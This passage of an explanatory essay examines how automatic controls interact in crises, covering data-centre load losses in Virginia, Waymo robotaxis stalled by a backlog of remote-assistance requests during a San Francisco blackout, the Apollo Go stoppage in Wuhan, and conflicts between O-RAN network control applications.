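Northern Virginia has one of the densest groups of data centres in the world, and they can strain the grid by disconnecting from it. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's protection system worked correctly. It disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried reconnecting it three times at each end, because faults caused by lightning or falling branches are often temporary.

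The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Because the fault was still there, each attempt caused another dip in voltage, to between 25% and 40% of normal. Five more dips came 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first, and none of the six lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

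A data centre gets through such a dip with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over instantly from the grid. Most designs use batteries and return to grid power automatically when the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these flywheel systems back to the grid by hand.

Some data centres also had a control that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, the site moved to its backup supply and stayed there until someone reconnected it. This rule is sensible for a single building because batteries can carry the load only briefly and several dips in a row suggest that the supply is unreliable, so the owner would rather run on generators until someone has checked. In slides, NERC (2025) called the scheme "3 strikes you're out".

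At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz as a result and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring it down. NERC judged that neither change threatened the grid, but operators had not expected a loss of this size from a fault that the line's protection had cleared correctly.

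Each control worked as intended, but their interaction caused the loss. If the line had waited just over a minute after each failed attempt to reconnect, no minute would have contained more than two dips and the counters would not have reached three. However, a longer wait would keep a line out of service longer when a temporary fault outlasts the first attempt. NERC advised utilities to consider data centres when they set the timing of these attempts, but a utility can do this only if it knows how the data centres count dips.

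Leaving reconnection to staff helps the grid only if sites coordinate their return, because hundreds of megawatts returning without warning would be a new disturbance. NERC recommended that agreements with large users limit how quickly they may reconnect. NERC (2026) later reviewed similar losses of load at cryptocurrency mines, which also use many voltage-sensitive computers.

About 1,500 MW disconnected in the same area again on 17 February 2025, and a much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the operator of the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, protection correctly removed a faulty 230 kV line from service at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 MW of data-centre load transferred to backup power. The voltage rose because the lines had suddenly become more lightly loaded. This high voltage made another 1,099 MW disconnect. (The two figures add up to more than the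 total of about 3,800 MW that PJM reported.)

The second wave of disconnections resembled the feedback in Spain, except that the equipment that disconnected in Virginia was consuming power. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. A counter set to three dips probably did not cause the first wave, because PJM describes only one fault. Removing the counters would therefore leave part of the problem in place. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early.

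### Changes to the rules

Red Eléctrica was due to begin using renewable plants to control voltage in the last quarter of 2025, according to EPRI. The panel went further in its final report, which makes 22 recommendations. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible, that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically, and that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommends ride-through for small solar systems and checks of relay settings at larger plants. Power Magazine notes that the recommendations are voluntary and that the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

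The lower voltage limit could help a great deal without any new device. If operators keep the voltage at or below 420 kV and plants must stay connected up to 435 kV, the grid has a 15 kV margin where it previously had little or none. But the Granada transformer tripped with its high-voltage side below 420 kV, so the margin protects a plant only if its relay is set for the voltage at the point where it measures.

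American data centres had no mandatory reliability standards in 2024. When NERC published its review in January 2025, it was still asking whether large users should have to register with it. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for these users by 31 December. The order came six days before the largest loss in Virginia. PJM expects the standards to leave out ride-through, which should follow in 2027.

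Texas moved sooner, with its regulator approving ride-through requirements for large users on 9 July 2026 that took effect on 1 August. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine article by Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity, reports these dates. In a May alert, NERC had also asked grid planners to collect data centres' UPS settings, the voltage at which they reconnect, and how fast their demand falls and returns.

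Planners in Texas encourage owners to supply this information. If a site's settings are in doubt, planners are to assume that it disconnects when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect. An owner who can show how the equipment actually behaves gets a more favourable assumption. Under the default assumption, every data centre in Virginia would have disconnected at the first voltage dip in 2024, but most of the load that was lost for hours stayed connected until the third.

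Savalia argues that data-centre companies should coordinate their settings with utilities now, before others write the rules for them. He admits that some existing equipment cannot ride through deeper dips and that some changes would take years. Riding through a dip also lets the disturbance reach further into the building, so owners accept more risk to their own computers for the sake of the grid. Voluntary cooperation may not be enough when the benefit goes mainly to others. Inverter-based generators (those that connect through power electronics, such as solar plants) had the same problem. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, and the generators later came under mandatory standards.

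### Choosing and testing settings in advance

Operators in Spain and Virginia could not have approved or stopped the individual trips, because relays act within about a second, and some act immediately. People can therefore oversee a relay only by choosing its threshold and delay, checking that it follows them, and making sure other equipment can respond before it trips.

In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) simulated overvoltage in four model grids to calculate how much a relay's delay matters. One of the grids reproduced the mechanism of the Spanish cascade. The fastest device in the models was a STATCOM, which uses power electronics to absorb or supply reactive power, and it began to act after 20 milliseconds. If a disturbance immediately pushed the voltage over a relay's threshold and the relay's delay was 20 milliseconds or less, nothing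 done after the disturbance could stop the relay from disconnecting the plant. With a delay of 160 milliseconds or more, the available devices could prevent every disconnection.

In one of the model grids, when relays had a 50-millisecond delay, using all 300 MVAr of available STATCOM capacity still left one relay with too little protection. With a 160-millisecond delay, 48 MVAr from the plants' own controls was enough. Across all four grids, 108 disturbances caused 1,363 trips when no device responded and none when the devices acted as planned. The extra tenth of a second was too short for a human operator to use, but it determined whether automatic controls could keep the plants connected.

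These results depend on knowing the relays in detail. Some relays stop their timer only when the voltage has fallen 2% below the threshold. Either this behavior or a small error in the measured voltage can change the required reserve as much as the delay does. Albustami and colleagues also deliberately gave their model grids very small voltage margins, so the number of trips does not show how often an ordinary grid would fail. A longer delay also exposes equipment to high voltage for longer, and the manufacturer has to confirm that the equipment can withstand it.

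A relay may not behave as a ride-through rule requires, even when the rule is clear. The North American standard for inverter-based generators requires them to stay connected for one second when the voltage is more than 10% above normal, measured on the high-voltage side of the plant's main transformer. Albustami and colleagues point out that a relay on the low-voltage side can reach its threshold while the high-voltage side is still in the range where the plant must stay connected. An inspector therefore needs to know both the relay's setting and where it measures the voltage.

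Control rooms could use the same information to predict trips. Albustami and Taha built a program that calculates from a grid's current state whether the next trip or switching operation would push any relay over its threshold. In their simulations, it flagged every event that led to further trips within the relays' delay, and it marked plants whose data was too poor to judge. A warning like this at 12:25 on 28 April might have prompted operators to reconnect shunt reactors while they still had minutes to do so. The program has worked only on models so far, and Spain's missing data would have limited it that day.

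Tests can reveal what documents leave out. Savalia describes raising and lowering a data centre's voltage by 10% before the centre enters service, with its computers running. This would expose an oversensitive UPS, but it would not reproduce the timing or depth of the 2024 dips, which cut the voltage by 60% or more. To test a counter that tracks these dips, engineers would have to repeat the whole sequence.

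The panel also recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even a harmless one, because a wrong setting may first become apparent during ordinary operation. EPRI's presentation, which draws on a 2023 talk by a Red Eléctrica employee, already charted how many plants overvoltage protection had tripped. In Virginia, the load losses of July 2024 and February 2025 did little damage, but both were warnings of the same problem. No mandatory ride-through standard was in force there when two and a half times as much load disconnected in July 2026.

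## How requests for human help stalled Waymo's cars in a blackout

Protective relays in Spain and Virginia acted before any person could step in, but some of Waymo's driverless taxis were stuck waiting for people during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights were dark. The cars stopped at intersections until a person confirmed that they could go, and so many sent requests at once that Waymo's staff fell behind.

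Waymo (2026), a sister company of Google, gave the most detailed account in a filing of 30 January 2026 with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The company counted 829 cars that had operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

### Why the cars waited for an answer

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. The car can do this without help, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. It then waits until someone responds.

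The filing does not explain what makes the software uncertain at one dark light and not at another. Plausible reasons are that human drivers do not always take turns at a large junction, and that police officers were directing traffic at some of them that day. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. With a small fleet, that was an easy choice, because a bad crossing could injure someone while a check took a few seconds. The checks had also worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

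Remote assistants give advice, which the cars' software can reject. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo also gave the figure of 70 assistants at a city hearing on 2 March, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

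In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, Waymo wrote that assistants normally answer within seconds and that cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies. The check at dark signals evidently worked differently, since cars waited, according to the filing. Waymo added that a car that loses its connection keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The public accounts include no such rule for a car that stayed connected but got no answer.

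### Five quiet hours and a backlog

For the first five hours, the cars crossed dark signals without notable trouble. Waymo began to call some of them back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for human help rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots. The surge may have come so late because of nightfall and heavier evening traffic, but the filing contains no explanation.

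The CPUC requires companies to log every stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 such stops in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders manually retrieved the rest. The CPUC had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute threshold.

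Later reports of "nearly 1,600" stops and about 60 cars moved by hand come from these figures. A summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, lists at least 63 manual retrievals. This matches the filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. The summary also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so this must be the number of stops. Waymo says that the log includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Dark signals therefore caused fewer than 1,593 long stops, though nobody outside the company can say how many fewer.

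CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo does not mention this and attributes the delays to the volume of requests. If the network failure contributed to the delays, adding assistants would not be enough, because they could not reach cars that had lost contact.

### How a queue for human attention grows

An invented example shows how a team that is large enough on a normal day can fall far behind. Suppose 800 cars each drive for two minutes between requests, and 70 assistants spend half a minute on each answer. Together the assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 5.7 minutes. In that time, it drives for two minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for about 3.2 minutes. At any moment, 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 450 are waiting.

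If N cars each drive Z minutes between requests and c assistants each take S minutes per request, the average wait is about N × S / c − Z − S. The formula applies only while every assistant is busy. If the result is negative, the assistants have time to spare.

| Situation | Cars | Assistants | Minutes driven between requests | Minutes per answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 800 | 70 | 60 | 0.5 | Almost none |
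| Blackout | 800 | 70 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 minutes |
| Blackout, harder questions | 800 | 70 | 2 | 1 | 8.4 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 800 | 140 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 minutes |
| Blackout, fewer cars | 300 | 70 | 2 | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Blackout, fewer requests | 800 | 70 | 6 | 0.5 | Almost none |

On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request an hour, which keeps only seven of the 70 assistants busy. A manager looking at that day's figures might conclude that the team was ten times too large.

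Waymo told Senator Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. This works when cars run into difficulties independently, because their requests then rarely coincide. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same request at once, much as high voltage reached many relays at once in Spain. Simultaneous requests can also overwhelm people who have to approve other automatic actions, including those of software agents.

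Better software can make the problem worse if it leads the company to cut staff. Waymo says its cars need help less and less often per mile and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If the ordinary number of requests halved and the company halved its team to 35, normal days would go as smoothly as before. But in a blackout like the one in the example, the wait would rise from 3.2 to 8.9 minutes. Bainbridge's observation that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in people applies to this team too.

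The example exaggerates how often Waymo's cars sent requests. At 140 answers a minute, the assistants would have handled 8,400 requests in an hour, more than the 7,000 dark signals the cars are known to have crossed that day. If each crossing had led to one half-minute request, and all the requests had come in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, 70 assistants would have been busy about 91% of the time and could just have kept up. In reality, only some crossings led to requests, and they were spread over many hours.

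A shortage of assistants probably does not explain the whole backlog, unless each answer took much longer than usual. But fewer than 70 people may have been able to help, because Waymo passes each request only to an assistant certified for that type of question, and the team was also serving other cities. Cars caught in traffic may also have sent many other requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that the queue of requests may have been managed badly. He has seen this at companies in the industry and warns that it can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone.

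Smith also noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who take requests in order of arrival may then spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front. A stalled car can also cause the cars behind it to request help, just as a failed server causes retries. Waymo has not said whether this happened on 20 December. It told the hearing that it had since set up a way to handle the most important problems first.

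### Ambulances, fire engines and the hotline

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services by delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about first responders' experience and mentioned only two cars that responders had moved.

City officials also struggled to reach the company. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages from the mayor to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension, he wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. His first messages received a thumbs-up emoji. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that her staff had cleared all the locations before 7 p.m. but had failed to tell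 him.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Calls to 911 rose by 40% that day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. In one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. The company counts the team that coordinates with emergency services among its 70 assistants. It has not said how much the hotline relied on the same people who helped the cars, but the two services were evidently not separate enough. A bulkhead would help, meaning staff who answer only first responders, however many cars are waiting. These staff would be idle most of the time, so they would be easy to cut to save money.

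### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's two main technical changes are an alert to staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase and the ability to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

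This should shorten the queue considerably. In the example, cars that drive six minutes between requests instead of two no longer have to wait, even with the original 70 assistants. But the change also removes a human check when street conditions are most unusual.

The argument for removing the check is that it had become repetitive. If cars request help to confirm that the lights are out, assistants give the same answer hundreds of times, and Waymo could send it once to the whole fleet instead. But knowing about the blackout is not enough to predict whether a driver on the cross street will stop, or to recognize that a person in the road is a police officer directing traffic. If assistants were also catching such mistakes, Waymo has given up some protection.

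How much protection the check provides depends on how often an assistant would have held a car back. Suppose the cars would have sent requests at 2,000 of the 7,000 crossings. If assistants would have prevented one unsafe crossing in every 500 requests, dropping the check would allow four unsafe crossings in a day. If the rate were one in 100,000, there would almost certainly be none. Waymo has not published this rate. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say even how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

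Human assistants also make mistakes. That report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car's software could have rejected the advice but did not. An assistant rushing to clear a long queue may well make more mistakes of this kind.

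Marking a region also applies one decision to hundreds of cars. Waymo therefore needs to decide who may mark a region, how closely the region must match the actual outage, and when the marking expires. The company has not published any of these rules.

Other robotaxi and trucking companies describe safeguards that do not depend on knowing the cause of a surge. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request goes unanswered for any reason. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This is a form of load shedding. In the example, it would remove the queue once about 450 cars had left the road. It works best early on, because cars crossing dark signals on their way to a depot may send more requests.

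Smith wants the industry's definitions to require something like Aurora's rule. When a car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's automation scale, in which the system may still need a person to take over. Waymo presents its cars as fully autonomous, a label that affects what the public and regulators expect. Pulling over would not have solved everything in San Francisco, because a car in the middle of a jammed intersection may have nowhere to go.

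### Stoppages with other causes

A warning about power cuts does not help a car that stops for another reason. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor had contacted the state in July about Waymo cars that made traffic worse on Independence Day.

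A larger stoppage happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Passengers got out without injury. In an official statement the next day, police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* also describes the system failure as an initial finding.

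Other explanations are less certain. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought lost communication was the likely cause. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a communication or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" in many cars at once. These are not official findings, and no official statement mentions a backlog of requests for help.

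The Wuhan incident therefore resembles San Francisco's in its result. One car that stops when its software is uncertain causes a small delay, but a hundred stopping together can block a city's roads. The two incidents need different remedies because they had different triggers. In San Francisco the trouble began outside the cars, and Waymo could send them information about it. If police in Wuhan are right, the fault was in Apollo Go's own system, and the company would need a way for cars to clear the road even when that system fails. More assistants would help only if the cars could still receive their advice.

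China responded by suspending new permits for cars that drive without human supervision, according to *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026). At the end of April, local authorities were still saying only that the cause was likely a system fault.

### Spare staff, emergency tests and California's rules

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, argues that people should be available when an automated system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote assistance and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. Both think a company should have to meet extra permit conditions once its fleet passes a certain size, according to a Reuters report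 in the Cyprus Mail.

The queue example partly supports Cummings, because doubling the staff cuts the wait from 3.2 minutes to about 20 seconds. But the extra people would have to be trained, certified and at their desks within minutes. Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after requests surged. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and then no number of assistants would be enough. Koopman's test would cover this case if it included blocked roads and cars with no connection.

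Waymo replied in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its current rulemaking. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals well, it had already found improvements, and incident managers were on duty around the clock. It also told Senator Markey that it could deploy more assistants when needed, but on 20 December it either deployed no extra assistants or deployed them too slowly. At the hearing, it would not say when it would increase its capacity.

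The company also opposed a mandatory response time for the customer support staff who help passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. The same argument could be made about remote assistance. It is a reasonable objection to requiring a fixed number of assistants per car, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker one to limiting how long a car may block an intersection, because a company could meet that limit with more staff, fewer cars or better software.

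Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, takes the opposite view from Cummings. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. His point supports giving cars a better fallback, but people would still need to deal with a car that is blocking an ambulance.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, has since adopted new rules. The DMV adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations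 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. A company must direct its cars out within two minutes of receiving the order, give first responders access to a manual override, and update its emergency plans every year, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains. The DMV may restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it, according to CDLLife, a trucking news site.

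The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department first proposed these rules in April 2025, before the blackout. It revised them twice, the second time in January 2026. The rules address the city's worst communication problems, and the 30-second limit would have ruled out the long waits on the hotline. But that limit covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars, so a company could answer every firefighter promptly while hundreds of its cars waited at intersections. An order to leave an area may also achieve little if the cars there are stuck in traffic or waiting for an assistant. Senator Markey's office says there are no federal standards for remote assistance.

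The CPUC has not required an emergency test. In August 2026 its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California over a protest from San Diego's public transport agency that cited the blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could check only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They had asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions and found its answer "responsive". They left road safety to the DMV and wider policy questions to the rulemaking that Waymo had said should not cover the blackout.

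The DMV has shown that it will restrict a company after repeated failures. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways because they kept entering construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show that its corrections work before the cars can return to freeways. Koopman is asking for the same kind of proof before an emergency happens.

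## When several automatic controllers share one mobile network

A mobile operator can run control programs from several suppliers on the same radio equipment, whereas a robotaxi company decides how all the software in its cars works together. One program may keep undoing another's changes even though neither is faulty. Kephart and Chess warned of such instability in 2003. Most of the evidence on these conflicts in mobile networks comes from simulations and small laboratory tests, not from outages.

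### What a mobile network adjusts by itself

A mobile network divides the country into overlapping cells, each served by radio equipment at a base station. Software adjusts how strongly each cell transmits. More power gives distant phones a better signal, but it uses more electricity and interferes with neighbouring cells. Software also controls handover, the transfer of a phone from one cell to another. A call may drop if the phone switches too late, and a phone that switches too readily may bounce between two cells. Load balancing shifts phones from busy cells to quieter ones, often by changing the same settings that control handover.

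Energy-saving software switches off cells that carry little traffic. It normally turns off capacity cells, which add speed in places that already have coverage, and leaves on the low-frequency cells that provide basic coverage. In *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps*, Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 cells, 45 of them capacity cells, using layouts and traffic patterns from Deutsche Telekom's network.

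In that simulation, power consumption fell by 28%, from about 44 to 32 kilowatts, while the share of users who got less speed than they requested rose from 9.3% to 13.1%. *ONDT* (2026), which describes a simulated network for testing control software, reports a similar trade-off, with about 35% less energy used for a rise of three to four percentage points.

### O-RAN's two controllers

Suppliers of mobile equipment traditionally built the control software into their own products. O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network) is a set of standards that lets operators combine equipment and control software from different companies. It defines two controllers, and operators install separate applications on each.

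The faster, near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps, which measure the network and send commands to base stations within 10 milliseconds to one second. The non-real-time controller runs rApps, which take a second or longer and often work over minutes. They cover a wider area, set policies for the xApps and can train machine-learning models. In Kryszkiewicz and colleagues' design, an rApp sets the load thresholds for switching cells on and off, and an xApp applies them to individual cells.

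Applications sometimes have to act in the right order. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) describes a test in which one company's rApp chose which simulated cell to switch off, and another company's xApp had to move the cell's users elsewhere first. The two applications worked together successfully, but their makers had planned for this. O-RAN has no mechanism for applications to determine one another's goals, so Kryszkiewicz and colleagues expect that closely linked applications will have to come from a single supplier. That would reduce the choice that O-RAN is meant to provide.

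### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

A direct conflict occurs when two applications set the same parameter to different values. For example, one raises a cell's transmission power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy. The controller can detect the conflict by comparing the commands before it sends them.

In an indirect conflict, the applications change different parameters that affect the same measure of performance. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of one xApp that allocates blocks of radio capacity and another that sets transmission power. Both affect download speed. To detect the conflict, the controller needs a map of which parameters affect which measurements.

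In an implicit conflict, controllers interfere with each other through a link that is not obvious. In an example from the same paper, one xApp changes a cell's bandwidth to use the radio spectrum more efficiently. This alters how many capacity blocks another xApp can divide among groups of users. Engineers may discover the link only after performance has changed.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says that O-RAN's specification does not clearly explain the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. The difference seems to depend partly on what engineers know. Once they find a hidden link and add it to the map, the controller can check for the resulting conflict as it would for any other indirect conflict. Conflicts can also arise between applications on different controllers. *COMIX* (2025) describes xApps that contradict an rApp's policy, and conflicts between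 xApps on separate controllers that manage neighbouring base stations.

### Two cells that never settle

Two sensible rules can form an endless loop. In a simple example, cells A and B have equal capacity. An energy saver turns A off when its load is below 30% and moves its users to B. A load balancer turns A back on when B's load exceeds 80% and returns those users, which puts A below 30% again.

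| Step | What happens | Load on A | Load on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both cells are on | 25% | 65% |
| 1 | The energy saver turns A off | Off | 90% |
| 2 | The load balancer wakes A | 25% | 65% |
| 3 | The energy saver turns A off again | Off | 90% |

Each controller meets its own goal. The energy saver turns off a lightly used cell, the load balancer relieves a crowded one, and a log of their actions would show only successes. But if the two alternate every five minutes, every phone in cell A changes cells 12 times an hour, and everyone has to share a crowded cell half the time.

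The loop occurs whenever A's load is below 30% and the two loads add up to more than 80%. The energy saver checks the first condition but not the second. If it also checked the total, it would leave A on while the total was 90% and turn it off later in the evening, when the total had fallen to, say, 75%. Lowering the energy saver's threshold to 20% would end the loop in the table, but a loop would still occur with A at 15% and B at 70%.

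The load balancer could also end the loop by moving enough users to A that both cells carried 45%. The energy saver would then leave A on. So whether the loop ends depends on how the load balancer distributes users, which the energy saver's supplier may not know.

Engineers call this back-and-forth switching "ping-pong". Kryszkiewicz and colleagues limit it by blocking further changes to a cell and its neighbours for a fixed time after each change. With a 30-minute block, cell A would change state only twice an hour, but B would stay at 90% for half an hour each time. Because the timer slows the loop without removing its cause, their rApp also checks for cells that change state twice within a short period, and adjusts the thresholds if it finds any.

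Even this coordinated pair overshot at first. The software turned off about 80% of the capacity cells before the rApp detected that too many users were getting slow service and began to turn cells back on. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that changing the size of the threshold adjustments could reduce the overshoot.

### Priority rules and the choice to intervene

The easiest way to stop the loop is to give one application priority. If the energy saver has priority, A stays off and B stays crowded. If the load balancer has priority, both cells stay on and the operator saves no energy. Either choice makes the network stable but gives up one of the two goals.

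In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a priority rule with a real base station, three Samsung phones and two xApps. Both xApps divided the cell's capacity between two groups of users. One favoured a priority group, and the other always gave each group half. With one phone in each group, both xApps calculated an equal split. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first xApp's formula gave that group about 58%, while the second still gave it 50%. Each xApp sent commands every ten seconds.

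This small disagreement caused large swings in speed. Without a rule for resolving conflicts, the standard deviation of the phones' download speeds averaged 2.96 megabits per second (Mbps). When the controller always rejected the second xApp's conflicting commands, the standard deviation fell 78%, to 0.65 Mbps. The average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbps, but this may be chance, because averages for individual runs with the rule ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbps.

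A controller can also judge each conflict separately. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated 13 base stations, 117 users and four xApps. They focused on conflicts between a coverage xApp that raises transmission power and an energy-saving xApp that lowers it. Their program predicts the weakest signal that both commands would produce together and allows for the size of its past errors. In 95% of the calibration cases, the error was at most 3.36 decibels.

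The operator required a signal of at least -95 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). If the predicted signal is at least -91.64 dBm, it should be strong enough even if the prediction is 3.36 dB too high, so the program allows both commands. If the prediction is below -98.36 dBm, the program blocks as much of the power cut as necessary. If the prediction is between these values, the program delays the cut and checks again half a second later. After two delays, it treats the case as a conflict to resolve.

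| Policy | Throughput | Energy used by radios | Decisions with signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 Mbps | 4,513 joules | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always wins | 76.8 Mbps | 4,426 joules | 78.5% |
| Case-by-case decisions | 80.2 Mbps | 4,396 joules | 58.2% |

Case-by-case decisions did best on all three measures, although the signal was still too weak more than half the time. Wadud and colleagues do not explain why allowing every power cut used the most energy. They report that case-by-case decisions led to 30% fewer interventions than fixed priority, but this figure excludes delays. In the run they describe in detail, the program intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts and delayed 101, so only 19 pairs of commands went through unchanged. No command it let through led to a signal below the minimum, but so few went through that this is limited evidence of safety.

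Intervening also has drawbacks, such as extra signalling and delay. In a simulation from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), four xApps produced an average of 118 conflict episodes per run. The program intervened in about 20% of them, postponed a decision in 67% and tolerated the rest. The net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times as high as under a policy of always intervening.

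That comparison favours a program that picks only the best cases. Averaged over all conflicts, the program's net benefit was 0.027, against 0.034 for always intervening. A simpler rule, which intervenes whenever the expected net benefit is positive, scored 0.047 with 53 interventions per run. These scores come from a formula whose weights an operator can choose, so they do not directly measure what users would notice.

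### Rollback and joint control

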